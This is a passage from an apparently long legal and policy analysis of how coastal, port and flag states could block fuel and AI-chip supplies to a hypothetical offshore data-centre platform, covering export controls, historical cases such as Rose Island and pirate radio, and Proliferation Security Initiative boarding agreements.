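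Italy went further with Rose Island, a platform that the engineer Giorgio Rosa built 11.6 kilometres off Rimini, about 500 metres outside the territorial sea. *La Repubblica Esperantista dell'Isola delle Rose* (Calabrese, 2024) describes plans to sell petrol there free of Italian tax. Rosa proclaimed a republic on 1 May 1968, with its own stamps and Esperanto as its language, although its only permanent resident was a castaway. The authorities suspected a scheme to earn money from tourists without paying tax. Patrols became so frequent that no boat could dock, and officers occupied the platform that June. Italy's highest administrative court refused to return it and ordered the builders to demolish it at their own expense. Navy divers set explosives in early 1969, and a storm completed the demolition at the end of February.

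Of these cases, the patrols off Rimini come closest to an interdiction of supplies, but they establish little about foreign ships because the boats probably came mostly from Italian ports, where Italy could control them. *Ritorno all'isola che non c'è*, an Italian law article, finds no fault with the outcome under the law of the time and calls a new Rose Island today "pure utopia" because coastal states' powers have grown since. That is convincing for a platform within 200 miles of land. The old cases help much less with the example platform, because both governments were dealing with structures on the seabed a few miles from their own coasts, and no foreign flag state stood in the way.

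The *Arctic Sunrise* case shows that a coastal state's authority over a platform does not always entitle it to stop a foreign ship nearby. On 18 September 2013, Greenpeace sent five inflatable boats from the Dutch-flagged ship to *Prirazlomnaya*, a Russian oil platform in Russia's EEZ, and two activists tried to climb it. Russian officers boarded the ship from a helicopter the next day and detained all 30 people aboard. The Netherlands brought a case under UNCLOS and won. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitral Tribunal Renders Award on the Merits* (2015) explains why the arbitrators rejected each legal basis for the boarding.

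Russia had first charged the activists with piracy, but piracy under UNCLOS requires an attack on another ship, and an oil platform is not one. Officials could punish entry into the 500-metre safety zone only through hot pursuit, an unbroken chase from the place of the offence, and the Russian pursuit had been interrupted. The tribunal accepted that a coastal state may enforce its laws on oil, gas and minerals in the EEZ, and may act against a ship that it reasonably suspects of planning a terrorist attack on a platform, but it found no evidence that either power applied. Russia later had to pay €5.4 million, according to Offshore Energy's *Russia ordered to pay €5.4M in 2013 Greenpeace arrest case*.

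A coastal state could not rely on these powers to board an ordinary gas carrier on its way to an unlicensed data centre in its EEZ, because delivering fuel is neither terrorism nor interference with the state's own oil and gas. Hot pursuit might be available if the carrier ignored an order to stay out of the safety zone, but the patrol would have to signal it to stop while it was still nearby and then pursue it without a break. The state would do better to act against the platform, which it governs.

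The table shows who may control deliveries at the platform, assuming no UN mandate or war changes the rules. In every case, the supply ship's flag state may also forbid the delivery.

| Location | Fixed or moored installation | Ship or drifting unit registered as a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Port or territorial sea | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| EEZ | Coastal state, if the platform has an economic purpose or interferes with its rights | Platform's flag state; the coastal state may claim control if the ship stays to run a data centre |
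| Continental shelf beyond 200 miles | Probably the coastal state, though a floating platform on anchors is open to dispute | Platform's flag state |
| High seas beyond every shelf | Flag state if registered; otherwise perhaps only the operator's home state, through its own law | Platform's flag state |

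## Stopping supplies in port, before a ship sails

Every ship that supplies the platform has to load somewhere, and a foreign merchant ship in port comes under local law. Customs officers can open its containers, hold its cargo or refuse it clearance to sail without asking the flag state. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice treated the power to regulate access to ports as part of a coastal state's sovereignty. A government can act in port without a warship, and a mistake usually leads to a delayed sailing and perhaps some compensation.

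Foreign warships and government ships on non-commercial service are immune, so a state that backed the platform could carry the chips on a naval supply ship. A merchant ship that enters port in distress also has some protection. The bigger limitation is that a state controls only its own ports, and the operator may be able to load in another state's.

### Whether a delivery to the high seas is an export

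Export controls require a government licence before certain goods leave a country. The US Export Administration Regulations, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), define an export as a shipment out of the United States "in any manner", and the goods need not arrive in another country. Server racks loaded in Houston for the example platform would therefore count as exports. Under EU customs law, it also matters whether goods leave EU territory, and EU trade statistics have a code for the high seas.

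The destination country of such an export is harder to determine, and many licence requirements depend on it. The closest American rule is section 744.7, on supplies for foreign ships in port. An exporter must check the countries where the ship is located and registered, and the country whose nationals control or charter it. A platform on the high seas is in no country, so only its registration and who controls or charters it would matter. By analogy, racks for a Panamanian-registered platform on charter to a Chinese company would count as exports to both Panama and China.

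The regulations are weaker once the chips are abroad. They define a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, which does not fit racks sent from a Malaysian warehouse to an unregistered barge on the open ocean. BIS could argue that American chips stay under its rules wherever they are, and that if the exporter knew about the second voyage, the original export was to the platform. The operator would still have a reasonable defence in a criminal case, because courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. BIS could remove that defence by amending the definition.

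The US Natural Gas Act raises a similar problem. It requires federal authorisation to export gas "from the United States to a foreign country", and a platform beyond national jurisdiction is not obviously in a foreign country.

### Licences and end-use rules for AI chips

The main American controls on AI chips cover the chips themselves under category 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A score of 4,800 is enough for the strictest category, and an Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000. Every GPU in the example platform's racks scores well above 4,800.

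Since a rule change on 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). They already needed one for China and many other countries. The change also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost worldwide but which BIS had never enforced.

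This leaves a gap for offshore platforms. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are not on the lists of restricted destinations, so a platform registered in one of them, with no Chinese owner or customers, could perhaps receive half a million GPUs without a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary may add jurisdictions, so the United States could respond by adding the platform's flag state.

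A separate end-use rule applies if the platform has Chinese customers. Exporters need a licence, whatever the destination, if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which is less than 0.2% of the number of GPUs on the example platform. Networked sites that work as one count together, so nineteen of Panthalassa's Ocean 3 nodes would cross the threshold if they pooled their computing for a Chinese company.

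Lawyers describe the rule's geographical reach slightly differently. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to a data centre "anywhere in the world", which includes the ocean. Holland & Knight refers to one "in any country", which arguably does not. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. An operator could argue from that wording that the rule stops at the 200-mile line, but BIS is unlikely to concede this about a worldwide rule.

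Exporters must also ask who will use a foreign data centre. Under the November rule, if the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the prohibited use. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) summarises older guidance, under which warning signs include an unknown installation address and a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling. The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more, and the example platform is a hundred times that size. A supplier would therefore find it hard to claim that it saw no warning signs in a gigawatt order addressed to map coordinates.

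The rule still applies after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator needs a new licence if it later starts serving Chinese-linked customers above the threshold. BIS could not easily enforce this at sea, but it could stop supplies of spare parts and upgrades.

BIS can also add the operator to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it goods covered by BIS's rules. In September 2025 BIS extended this requirement to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the extension that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed operator could buy through a subsidiary that is not itself listed, provided no other control applied.

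The legal basis for part of the November rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that computing services fell outside its regulations, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over them. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but it is not yet law. A successful challenge would probably weaken BIS's control over the rental of chips already abroad more than its control over shipments of racks, which are ordinary goods crossing a border.

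A government can approve exports with conditions instead of banning them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the conditions, which include independent testing and limits on remote access. BIS could license exports to an offshore platform on similar terms and add a right to inspect the platform, which would be useful because there would be no host government to let inspectors in.

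Congress may soon require chip tracking. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the act cleared its last committee hurdle for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass. Chipmakers could check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, since signals cannot travel faster than light. Over a satellite link in mid-ocean, this would give only a rough position, but that might be enough to show that the chip had left Malaysia.

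### Holding cargo and refusing ships

Customs officers enforce these rules by detaining cargo on the dock, but they rely heavily on paperwork, which smugglers falsify. In a case that American prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels on chips and declared them as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". The example platform's 9,000 tonnes of racks would be difficult to disguise this way, but an operator could split them among ports and send them to a meeting point at sea.

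A port state can also refuse entry to ships because of where they have been. Since 1992, a ship that calls at a Cuban port to trade has generally been unable to load or unload cargo in the United States for 180 days. A similar rule for ships that had supplied an offshore platform would not require proof of what a ship had delivered on a particular voyage. It would matter to a shipping company that regularly carries American gas, but not to an operator who bought one LNG carrier and used it only for the platform. The EU has shut its ports to hundreds of tankers that carry Russian oil, but many still sail between Russia and Asia.

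Under world trade law, a port state might be freer to ban gas sales to the example platform than to a neighbouring country. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade restricts bans on exports "destined for the territory of any other contracting party", and the platform is not in any state's territory. No trade panel has ruled on such a case.

Most governments have no law that forbids supplying a data centre. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative have promised to inspect suspect cargo in their ports, but their promise concerns weapons of mass destruction. A state that wanted to detain an ordinary gas cargo would first have to pass a law or make an order covering it.

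### Penalties, insurers and registries

American law also applies to companies whose goods never pass through an American port. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS controls many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. In July 2025 a US supplier of chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million over exports to a Chinese customer on the US Entity List.

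Morgan Lewis points to General Prohibition 10, which forbids financing, transporting, storing or servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It could apply to the shipping company that carried the racks, its bank and the technicians who installed them. It would not apply to the LNG, because supplying gas to the platform violates no export rule. To stop the gas, the United States would need a sanctions order, which a president can issue after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat.

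Insurers would probably be the first to respond to such an order. The International Group of P&I Clubs, made up of a dozen mutual insurers, insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liability, and LNG terminals are unlikely to admit a carrier without reputable insurance. A government could also press the carrier's registry to strike it off, as Panama has done with sanctioned tankers. Unless the carrier found another flag, it would be stateless and easier to board. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate chip evasion, which small registry states would take seriously.

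Russia's Arctic LNG 2 project gives some idea of how well sanctions work against gas shipments. After the United States imposed sanctions, carriers with obscure owners began loading there in August 2024, but nobody bought the cargoes for about a year. The sanctions made the trade slow and expensive until China decided to ignore them and a terminal in the south of the country started taking the cargoes.

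### How Europe tried to starve the pirate radio stations

European governments faced a very similar problem in the 1960s, when commercial radio stations broadcast from ships anchored outside territorial waters. The ships flew foreign flags or none, and navies were reluctant to board them. In January 1965 the Council of Europe opened for signature the European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts Transmitted from Stations outside National Territories.

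The agreement gave no state a right to board a foreign ship. Members promised to punish a station's operators, its suppliers and carriers, and anyone who knowingly helped it by repairing equipment or making programmes or advertisements. The promise also covered people on a member's ships and the member's own nationals on the high seas. Helping a ship in distress or protecting human life remained legal. Members could choose to apply the rules to platforms on the seabed too.

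Britain banned supplying offshore radio stations in the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, with a maximum prison sentence of two years. The ban covered food and anything else for the "sustentation or comfort" of those on board, but boatmen could still fetch people who were ill. The Act took effect at midnight on 14 August, by which time most of the remaining stations had closed.

| Station | Position | Outcome |
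|---|---|---|
| Radio 355 | off Essex | closed in early August 1967 |
| Radio London | off Essex | closed on 14 August 1967 |
| Radio Scotland | off eastern Scotland | closed on 14 August 1967 |
| Radio 270 | off Yorkshire | closed on 14 August 1967 |
| Radio Caroline, two ships | off Essex and the Isle of Man | carried on until March 1968; returned in 1972 |
| Radio Veronica | off the Netherlands | closed on 31 August 1974 |
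| Radio Noordzee | off the Netherlands | closed on 31 August 1974 |

Radio Caroline kept going by moving its business to Amsterdam. The Netherlands had no such law yet, so supply boats could sail legally from Dutch ports, although the trip was much longer than from Essex. But British companies now risked prosecution if they advertised on the station, and it fell behind with its bills. On 3 March 1968 the Dutch company that ran the supply boats towed both of the station's ships to Amsterdam over the debt.

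The Netherlands closed its ports to the offshore radio stations only in September 1974, nine years after the agreement. Veronica and Noordzee stopped broadcasting. Caroline, by then back at sea off the Dutch coast, moved towards Essex, and a sister station on the same ship ran its business from Spain. Small boats continued to bring supplies, some secretly from England.

In August 1985 the British government stationed a chartered ship near Radio Caroline and a newer offshore station, Laser 558, to watch for supply boats. Officials noted which boats came so that they could prosecute the crews ashore. Laser's ship, with failing generators and few supplies, sailed into port that November, but Caroline stayed at sea.

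The supply ban therefore worked best on stations that wanted to remain respectable businesses, and the loss of advertising probably did more damage than the loss of diesel. A data centre depends on its customers as the stations depended on advertisers, and a government could make it a crime for its own companies to buy computing from the platform. Customers elsewhere could still pay, as Caroline's foreign advertisers did. Governments have more leverage over a data centre's fuel than they had over a radio ship's, because a radio ship needed only a few boatloads of diesel and food, whereas the example platform burns 3,500 tonnes of LNG a day and cannot get it from a fishing boat at night.

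### The example platform's ships in port

The LNG carrier can load at terminals in some twenty countries. The example platform's 1.3 million tonnes a year is about 0.3% of world LNG trade, so almost any exporter could supply it. The United States, Australia and Qatar sell around 60% of the world's LNG, but if all three refused, the operator could still turn to Russia, Nigeria, Malaysia and others. Port action against the gas would need something like the 1965 agreement, with nearly every exporter taking part, because the operator would look for any that had not joined. Insurers and shipping companies could make it harder to find a supplier, because the carrier needs willing partners every three weeks.

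The cargo ship carrying the racks is a much better target, because the chips come from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and three companies produce nearly all of the advanced memory they need. The United States can therefore act before the racks reach a port. Huawei makes alternative chips, but BIS has warned that using advanced Chinese chips probably breaks US rules too, and China would have to spare a very large number of them.

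Smuggling figures give some idea of how much might get through anyway. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the best-known estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median rate, collecting the example platform's 485,000 GPUs would take about three and a half years. A 100-megawatt platform would need a tenth as many, which would take roughly four months.

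The estimate is two years old, and later cases are larger. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports charges in March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. A senator's office has counted at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At that minimum, those eight would cover only about 6% of the example platform's $13 billion rack bill. The true total is unknown outside the networks, since prosecutors see only the cases they catch. A smuggler supplying the platform would also have to bring everything to one place, where satellites could watch it arrive, whereas smugglers in China can spread chips among many buildings.

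Small supply vessels are the hardest to control in port by licence alone, because they can sail from any harbour within range with a few trays of GPUs among the stores. Port officers, like a navy, would do best to take the trays and let the vessel go. If they hold it, the people on the data centre will soon run short of stores, and the operator could ask for help from the nearest port willing to send a boat. The 1965 agreement anticipated this problem with its exception for human life.

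## Boarding with the flag state's consent under the Proliferation Security Initiative

Once a supply ship has left the territorial sea, a government that wants to search it normally needs the flag state's consent. The flag state can consent for any reason, without a treaty. In practice, consent is often hard to get quickly, because someone has to find an official with the authority to give it while the ship sails on. Governments designed the PSI and its associated boarding treaties largely to address this problem.

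### The *So San*

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate *Navarra* stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea after a tip from American intelligence. According to *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005), the boarding party found 15 short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, a component of rocket fuel, under sacks of cement. The ship was North Korean-owned and registered in Cambodia, though sources differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. The Spanish treated it as stateless, which allowed them to board.

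They then had to let the ship go. Yemen had bought the missiles from North Korea, and no law that Spain or the United States could enforce prohibited the sale. Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or to buy more. Dunne (2013), who used to run counter-proliferation policy at British customs, doubts in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that even the search was lawful. He argues that if the Spanish boarded to find out which state the ship belonged to, it is hard to see why they needed to look in the hold.

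President George W. Bush announced the PSI in Krakow on 31 May 2003, and that September the United States and ten allies published its founding text, the Statement of Interdiction Principles. The PSI has no secretariat, and a state joins by endorsing the statement. A group of 21 participants plans meetings and exercises. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) counted 105 participating countries and the Holy See. By April 2025 the number had reached 115, according to Raul Pedrozo's *Using the Proliferation Security Initiative to Disrupt Iran's Oil Shipments* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The Congressional Research Service lists Russia as a participant since 2004, but Pedrozo says it is not one.

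The PSI would not have solved the problem of the *So San*'s cargo. Dunne imagines the same voyage today, with the ship openly flying the Cambodian flag. Spain would ask Cambodia, now a PSI participant, for permission to board and search. Spain could seize the missiles only if they broke Cambodian law, which would depend on whether Cambodia had written the later UN sanctions on North Korea into its own law. The PSI would help only in that a Cambodian official would already know what such a request was about.

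### What participants promise

The statement, which the French Foreign Ministry's *Proliferation Security Initiative* reproduces, covers weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and "related materials". A state's promises under it depend on the state's role in relation to a suspect ship.

As flag states, participants promise not to carry such cargo and to search their own ships if they reasonably suspect them of carrying it. They may search anywhere except in another state's territorial sea. They also promise to "seriously consider" letting other states board their ships and seize the cargo, but they can refuse a request after considering it without breaking that promise.

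Coastal states promise to stop and search suspect ships in their internal waters, territorial seas and contiguous zones. This is the Initiative's most legally doubtful commitment, because a freighter carrying missile parts to another country may be in innocent passage through the territorial sea, and may have broken none of the few laws that a coastal state can enforce in its contiguous zone.

Port states have the strongest legal basis for interdiction. They promise to inspect suspect cargo that changes ships in their ports, and to require vessels to submit to a search before entering.

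These commitments apply only as far as national and international law already allow, so endorsing them creates no new powers, as Dunne stresses. Joining the PSI does not let a government's warships board a foreign freighter they could not board before. The statement can have an effect through domestic law, because participants agree to review their own rules and fill the gaps. For example, a country might make it a crime to move centrifuge parts through its ports, which would give its customs officers a reason to open the container.

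The PSI covers only commercial transport. According to the Congressional Research Service, for example, PSI states could not lawfully have intercepted the Pakistani military C-130 that picked up missiles in North Korea in 2002.

### How a boarding request works

The United States has gone further than the initiative's Statement of Interdiction Principles by signing ship-boarding agreements with 11 flag states. The first, in 2004, were with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Agreements with Croatia, Cyprus, Belize, Malta, Mongolia, the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed. Most of these states run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. According to a 2012 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, ships from such registries made more than 70% of reported sea transfers of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and drugs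 over two decades.

The U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements* describes the agreements as modelled on arrangements against drug smuggling. A 2004 drugs treaty between the United States and Liberia, which Liberia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, follows nearly the same sequence of steps as the boarding agreements.

Suppose a US destroyer meets a Marshall Islands freighter that American intelligence suspects of carrying missile parts. The US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* allows a boarding only if the ship is in commercial or private use and outside every state's territorial sea. The Americans also need reasonable grounds to suspect that it is carrying weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or related materials to or from a state or group "of proliferation concern".

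The US Coast Guard then sends a request to the Marshall Islands' Commissioner of Maritime Affairs. The request gives the ship's name, position, home port, origin and destination, its identification number if known, and the reason for the suspicion. The commissioner's office must acknowledge the request at once and answer within four hours. Private companies based in Virginia run the day-to-day operations of the Marshall Islands and Liberian registries, so the people who check the records may work near Washington.

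If the ship is on the register, the Marshall Islands can send its own police, let the United States board, conduct a joint boarding, or refuse. If the registry cannot confirm the ship's nationality in time, the government may still permit the boarding, or it may deny that the ship is Marshallese, which would leave the ship without a nationality.

The boarding team may carry arms, inspect the papers, question the crew and search the cargo. If it finds evidence, the United States needs the Marshall Islands' permission to detain the ship and must then wait for its instructions. The Marshall Islands has the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute the crew under its own law. It can waive that right by telephone and confirm the waiver in writing later, and the United States may then apply American law.

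These terms are reciprocal, at least on paper. The Marshall Islands could ask to have officers from its National Police board an American merchant ship.

### What silence means

The agreements differ most on what happens when the flag state does not answer.

| Flag state | Signed | If the flag state does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | February 2004 | Permission assumed after two hours |
| Panama | May 2004 | Permission assumed after two hours |
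| Marshall Islands | August 2004 | Permission to board and search assumed after four hours |
| Belize | August 2005 | After two hours, the boarding state must try to make contact; if it fails, it may check the ship's papers and then search |
| Bahamas | August 2008 | No boarding without actual consent |

The terms of the Liberian and Panamanian agreements come from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Pedrozo's Lieber Institute article confirms that boarding a Bahamian ship always requires the Bahamas' consent. The same is true of Croatia. The Bahamian agreement was not yet in force when the State Department published it.

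In the Marshall Islands agreement, the four hours start when the registry acknowledges the request. Read literally, the agreement means that the four hours would never start if the registry never acknowledged the request, although the registry would be breaking its duty to reply immediately. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* handles this better in one respect, because it allows a boarding if the Americans cannot reach anyone. But Belize can ask for more information or more time, so an official who responds can delay the boarding without refusing it.

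The agreements also divide control of the cargo differently. Belize keeps jurisdiction over anything found on its ships, and its agreement contains no general waiver, although Belize may hand over forfeited goods afterwards. Under the US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas*, the Bahamas may let the United States take jurisdiction on conditions it sets. The US Coast Guard is expected to do the boarding, and the US Navy may step in only if the Coast Guard is not readily available and the Bahamas has approved.

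All three texts exclude a ship registered with one party if it is flying the flag of a state outside the agreement under a bareboat charter. A bareboat charter is a lease of the ship without its crew, and some registries let the lessee fly their flag for the length of the lease. A Marshall Islands freighter leased and reflagged in this way would fall outside the agreement, even though its permanent registration remained in the Marshall Islands.

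### The SUA Protocol

Each of these agreements covers the ships of only two countries. The SUA Convention, a treaty against violence at sea whose initials stand for "suppression of unlawful acts", offers a wider boarding procedure. Governments adopted the convention in 1988, after hijackers seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, and added the procedure in 2005 as Article 8bis, through a protocol. The protocol, which entered into force in 2010, also makes it a crime to ship weapons of mass destruction and certain related goods.

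The steps are much the same as in the American agreements. A patrol ship meets a vessel from another member state beyond any territorial sea and has reasonable grounds to suspect a crime under the protocol. The patrol ship's government asks the flag state to confirm the vessel's nationality and then to authorise a boarding. The flag state may agree, with or without conditions, carry out the search itself or jointly, or refuse.

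Article 8bis forbids boarding without the flag state's express authorisation, so a failure to reply normally does not permit boarding. But a state party can notify the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, that others may board its ships if it does not answer a request within four hours. It can also give general permission in advance, and it may withdraw either notice at any time.

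The flag state has jurisdiction over the ship, cargo and crew, but may let another state with a claim to jurisdiction under the convention exercise it instead. Before asking to board at sea, a government must consider whether it could act more safely at the next port. This requirement would weigh heavily against boarding a loaded LNG carrier at sea.

About fifty states had joined the protocol by the mid-2020s, fewer than half the number that have endorsed the PSI. The parties include Panama, the Marshall Islands and the United States, which ratified in 2015, but not China or India. No state appears to have publicly reported a boarding under Article 8bis.

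### What the PSI has stopped

In October 2003 the German-owned *BBC China* was taking Malaysian-made centrifuge parts, supplied through the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, to Libya for its nuclear programme. American, British, German and Italian officials worked together, and the owner agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors unloaded the parts. Officials cited this case more often than any other as a PSI success, but it involved no boarding on the high seas.

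Some officials in the Bush administration credited the PSI with the operation, but John Wolf, then an assistant secretary of state, told the magazine *Arms Control Today* that it had been separate. The countries involved already had the powers they used and could have cooperated without the PSI. The shipowner's agreement mattered more than any of those powers.

The case of the *Light* was closer to the situation the boarding agreements were written for. In May 2011 the US destroyer *McCampbell* caught up with the Belizean-flagged freighter south of Shanghai. The ship had come from North Korea, and the Americans suspected it of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize gave permission to board, but the North Korean master refused several times. The Belize agreement allows necessary force when someone obstructs a boarding team, but the Americans chose to follow the ship while diplomats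 pressed governments in the region. The *Light* turned back to North Korea without being searched.

The Americans therefore stopped the delivery but never proved what was on board. Pedrozo writes that the Belize agreement is the only one of the 11 that a government has used to support an interdiction, and almost certainly means this case.

In May 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited the PSI with 11 interdictions in nine months. A year later Under Secretary Robert Joseph reported "roughly two dozen" occasions between April 2005 and April 2006, and that July he spoke of more than 30 shipments. These totals are hard to assess because neither official published a list that outsiders could check.

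In 2008 the United States described five cases to PSI participants, which the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* summarises:

- A European government refused an export licence for coolers that American intelligence linked to Iran's nuclear programme.
- A state stopped steel plates on their way to Iran and sent them back.
- Authorities intercepted American equipment bound for Syria.
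- An Asian country stopped a chemical for rocket motors that was on its way to Iran.
- A country refused to let a Syrian aircraft fly over it to North Korea.

None of the descriptions mentions a boarding on the high seas. Most of the cases look like the ordinary work of customs and licensing officials. Dunne describes the PSI in the same way, writing that most of its interdictions happen in port and that boardings in international waters are among the least likely kinds.

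Nobody can check the totals because governments keep the intelligence behind most interdictions secret and the PSI has no procedure for deciding which operations count as its own. The Congressional Research Service adds that some interdictions might have happened without the PSI, and that a rising number could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. The Nautilus Institute (2011), a security research group, concluded that the focus on interdiction had "probably constrained some trade" or at least made traders change tactics.

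The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how American agencies ran the PSI. In 2006 it recommended that the Defense and State Departments set clear roles, develop indicators for measuring results and work out how to remove obstacles to interdictions. Congress endorsed the recommendations in a 2007 law. In 2008 the GAO found that the president had not issued the directive to agencies that the law required, and in 2012 it was still asking for better measures of effectiveness. The audits did not test whether the PSI had reduced smuggling.

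### Objections from China, India and Indonesia

China fears that PSI states could stop its ships in their territorial seas. It would rather strengthen existing treaties or create a new arrangement in which every country had a say. Supporters reply that the statement leaves the right of innocent passage intact. According to the Lieber Institute article, the dispute continues because states interpret that right differently.

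China also has an older reason for distrust. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, and inspectors found none. In 2004, when the Security Council was drafting Resolution 1540 on keeping such weapons from terrorists, the drafters removed the word "interdict" because China objected.

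India has attended PSI exercises as an observer but has not joined. It does not want other navies conducting interdictions in the Indian Ocean, where it considers itself the leading power. Despite American assurances, it also worries that a change in American policy could lead to the PSI being used against cargo for India's own weapons programme.

India has some reason to worry, because the statement defines states "of proliferation concern" as those that the participants involved decide should face interdiction, so a few governments could in principle choose a new target. Other states would still need India's consent to board an Indian ship on the high seas, but they would need only Liberia's consent to board a Liberian ship carrying Indian cargo. The American plan in 2025 to use the PSI against tankers carrying Iranian oil probably did not reassure Indian officials that the PSI's scope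 would stay narrow.

Indonesia objects that the PSI is an American project outside international norms, and would consider joining only if the UN ran it. The reply is that flag states may let others board their ships without asking the UN, and that the PSI creates no power for the Security Council to approve. This answers the claim that the PSI is illegal well, but does not address who chooses the targets. Indonesia's absence also has practical drawbacks, because the country lies beside the Strait of Malacca, one of the busiest shipping routes in the world. Malaysia, on the other side of the strait, attended a PSI exercise as an observer in 2007 and joined later.

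### The example platform's ships under three flags

If the example platform's LNG carrier flies the Liberian flag, the United States has a working channel to the registry. It is doubtful that gas for a data centre could count as weapons-related cargo, and if it does not, the boarding agreement does not apply. Liberia could still agree to a boarding as a favour, but the United States could not treat two hours without a reply as consent.

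The two-hour deadline matters little. At 19 knots the carrier covers 38 nautical miles in that time, and a navy that spotted it several days from the platform could wait much longer for the flag state's answer.

Permission to search would also achieve very little, because the cargo of an LNG carrier is already known. The Americans would need Liberia's agreement to turn the ship around or hold it, which is a much bigger request. They would also want that agreement to cover the use of force, and even then they might not use force, as with the *Light*.

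A search would be more useful on the cargo ship that brings the server racks, because it could show whether the containers hold controlled chips. To seize the chips, Liberia would have to find a law of its own that the shipment broke, or let the United States enforce its export controls. Otherwise the ship would sail on, as the *So San* did. A search of the small supply vessel could turn up a few trays of GPUs, but seizing them would need a legal basis too.

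With all three ships, the United States could also ask the master for consent. It holds that a master can consent to a boarding on the flag state's behalf, although the master can limit what the boarding party does and cannot agree to a seizure. The master of a chartered LNG carrier might let officers see the papers to avoid a delay, but is unlikely to give up a cargo worth tens of millions of dollars.

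A request to board a Chinese-flagged ship, including one on Hong Kong's large register, would go through diplomats with no agreed deadline. China could consent, as it eventually did with the *Yinhe*, but it would have little reason to if Chinese companies owned the platform or rented its computers.

A flag state outside the PSI may still be willing to consent to a boarding. The Comoros, which runs an open registry, was not on the Congressional Research Service's 2018 list of participants, but it could consent because consent does not depend on PSI membership. The United States would have to reach the right official without an agreed procedure, and it would have to treat a lack of reply as a refusal.

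The operator could respond by changing the carrier's flag between voyages. The carrier's owner could lease it to a company in a country that refuses boarding requests and register the lease there. If the United States relied on Liberia's permission for one delivery, it might have to ask another government three weeks later.

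## Whether AI chips and fuel count as weapons-related cargo, and what a new agreement would add

A flag state can consent to a boarding whatever the ship is carrying, so the cargo matters only if the government seeking to board wants to rely on existing commitments. The short deadlines in the American boarding agreements, the procedure in the SUA Protocol and the promises of PSI participants all depend on a connection with weapons of mass destruction. If server racks or natural gas have that connection, a navy can use these arrangements to seek the flag state's consent.

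### Three definitions of covered cargo

The PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles covers "related materials" without defining them, but it does limit who can be a target. Participants choose targets only from among states and groups that are trying to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or that trade in such weapons, delivery systems or related materials. A company that only rents out computing does not fit that description.

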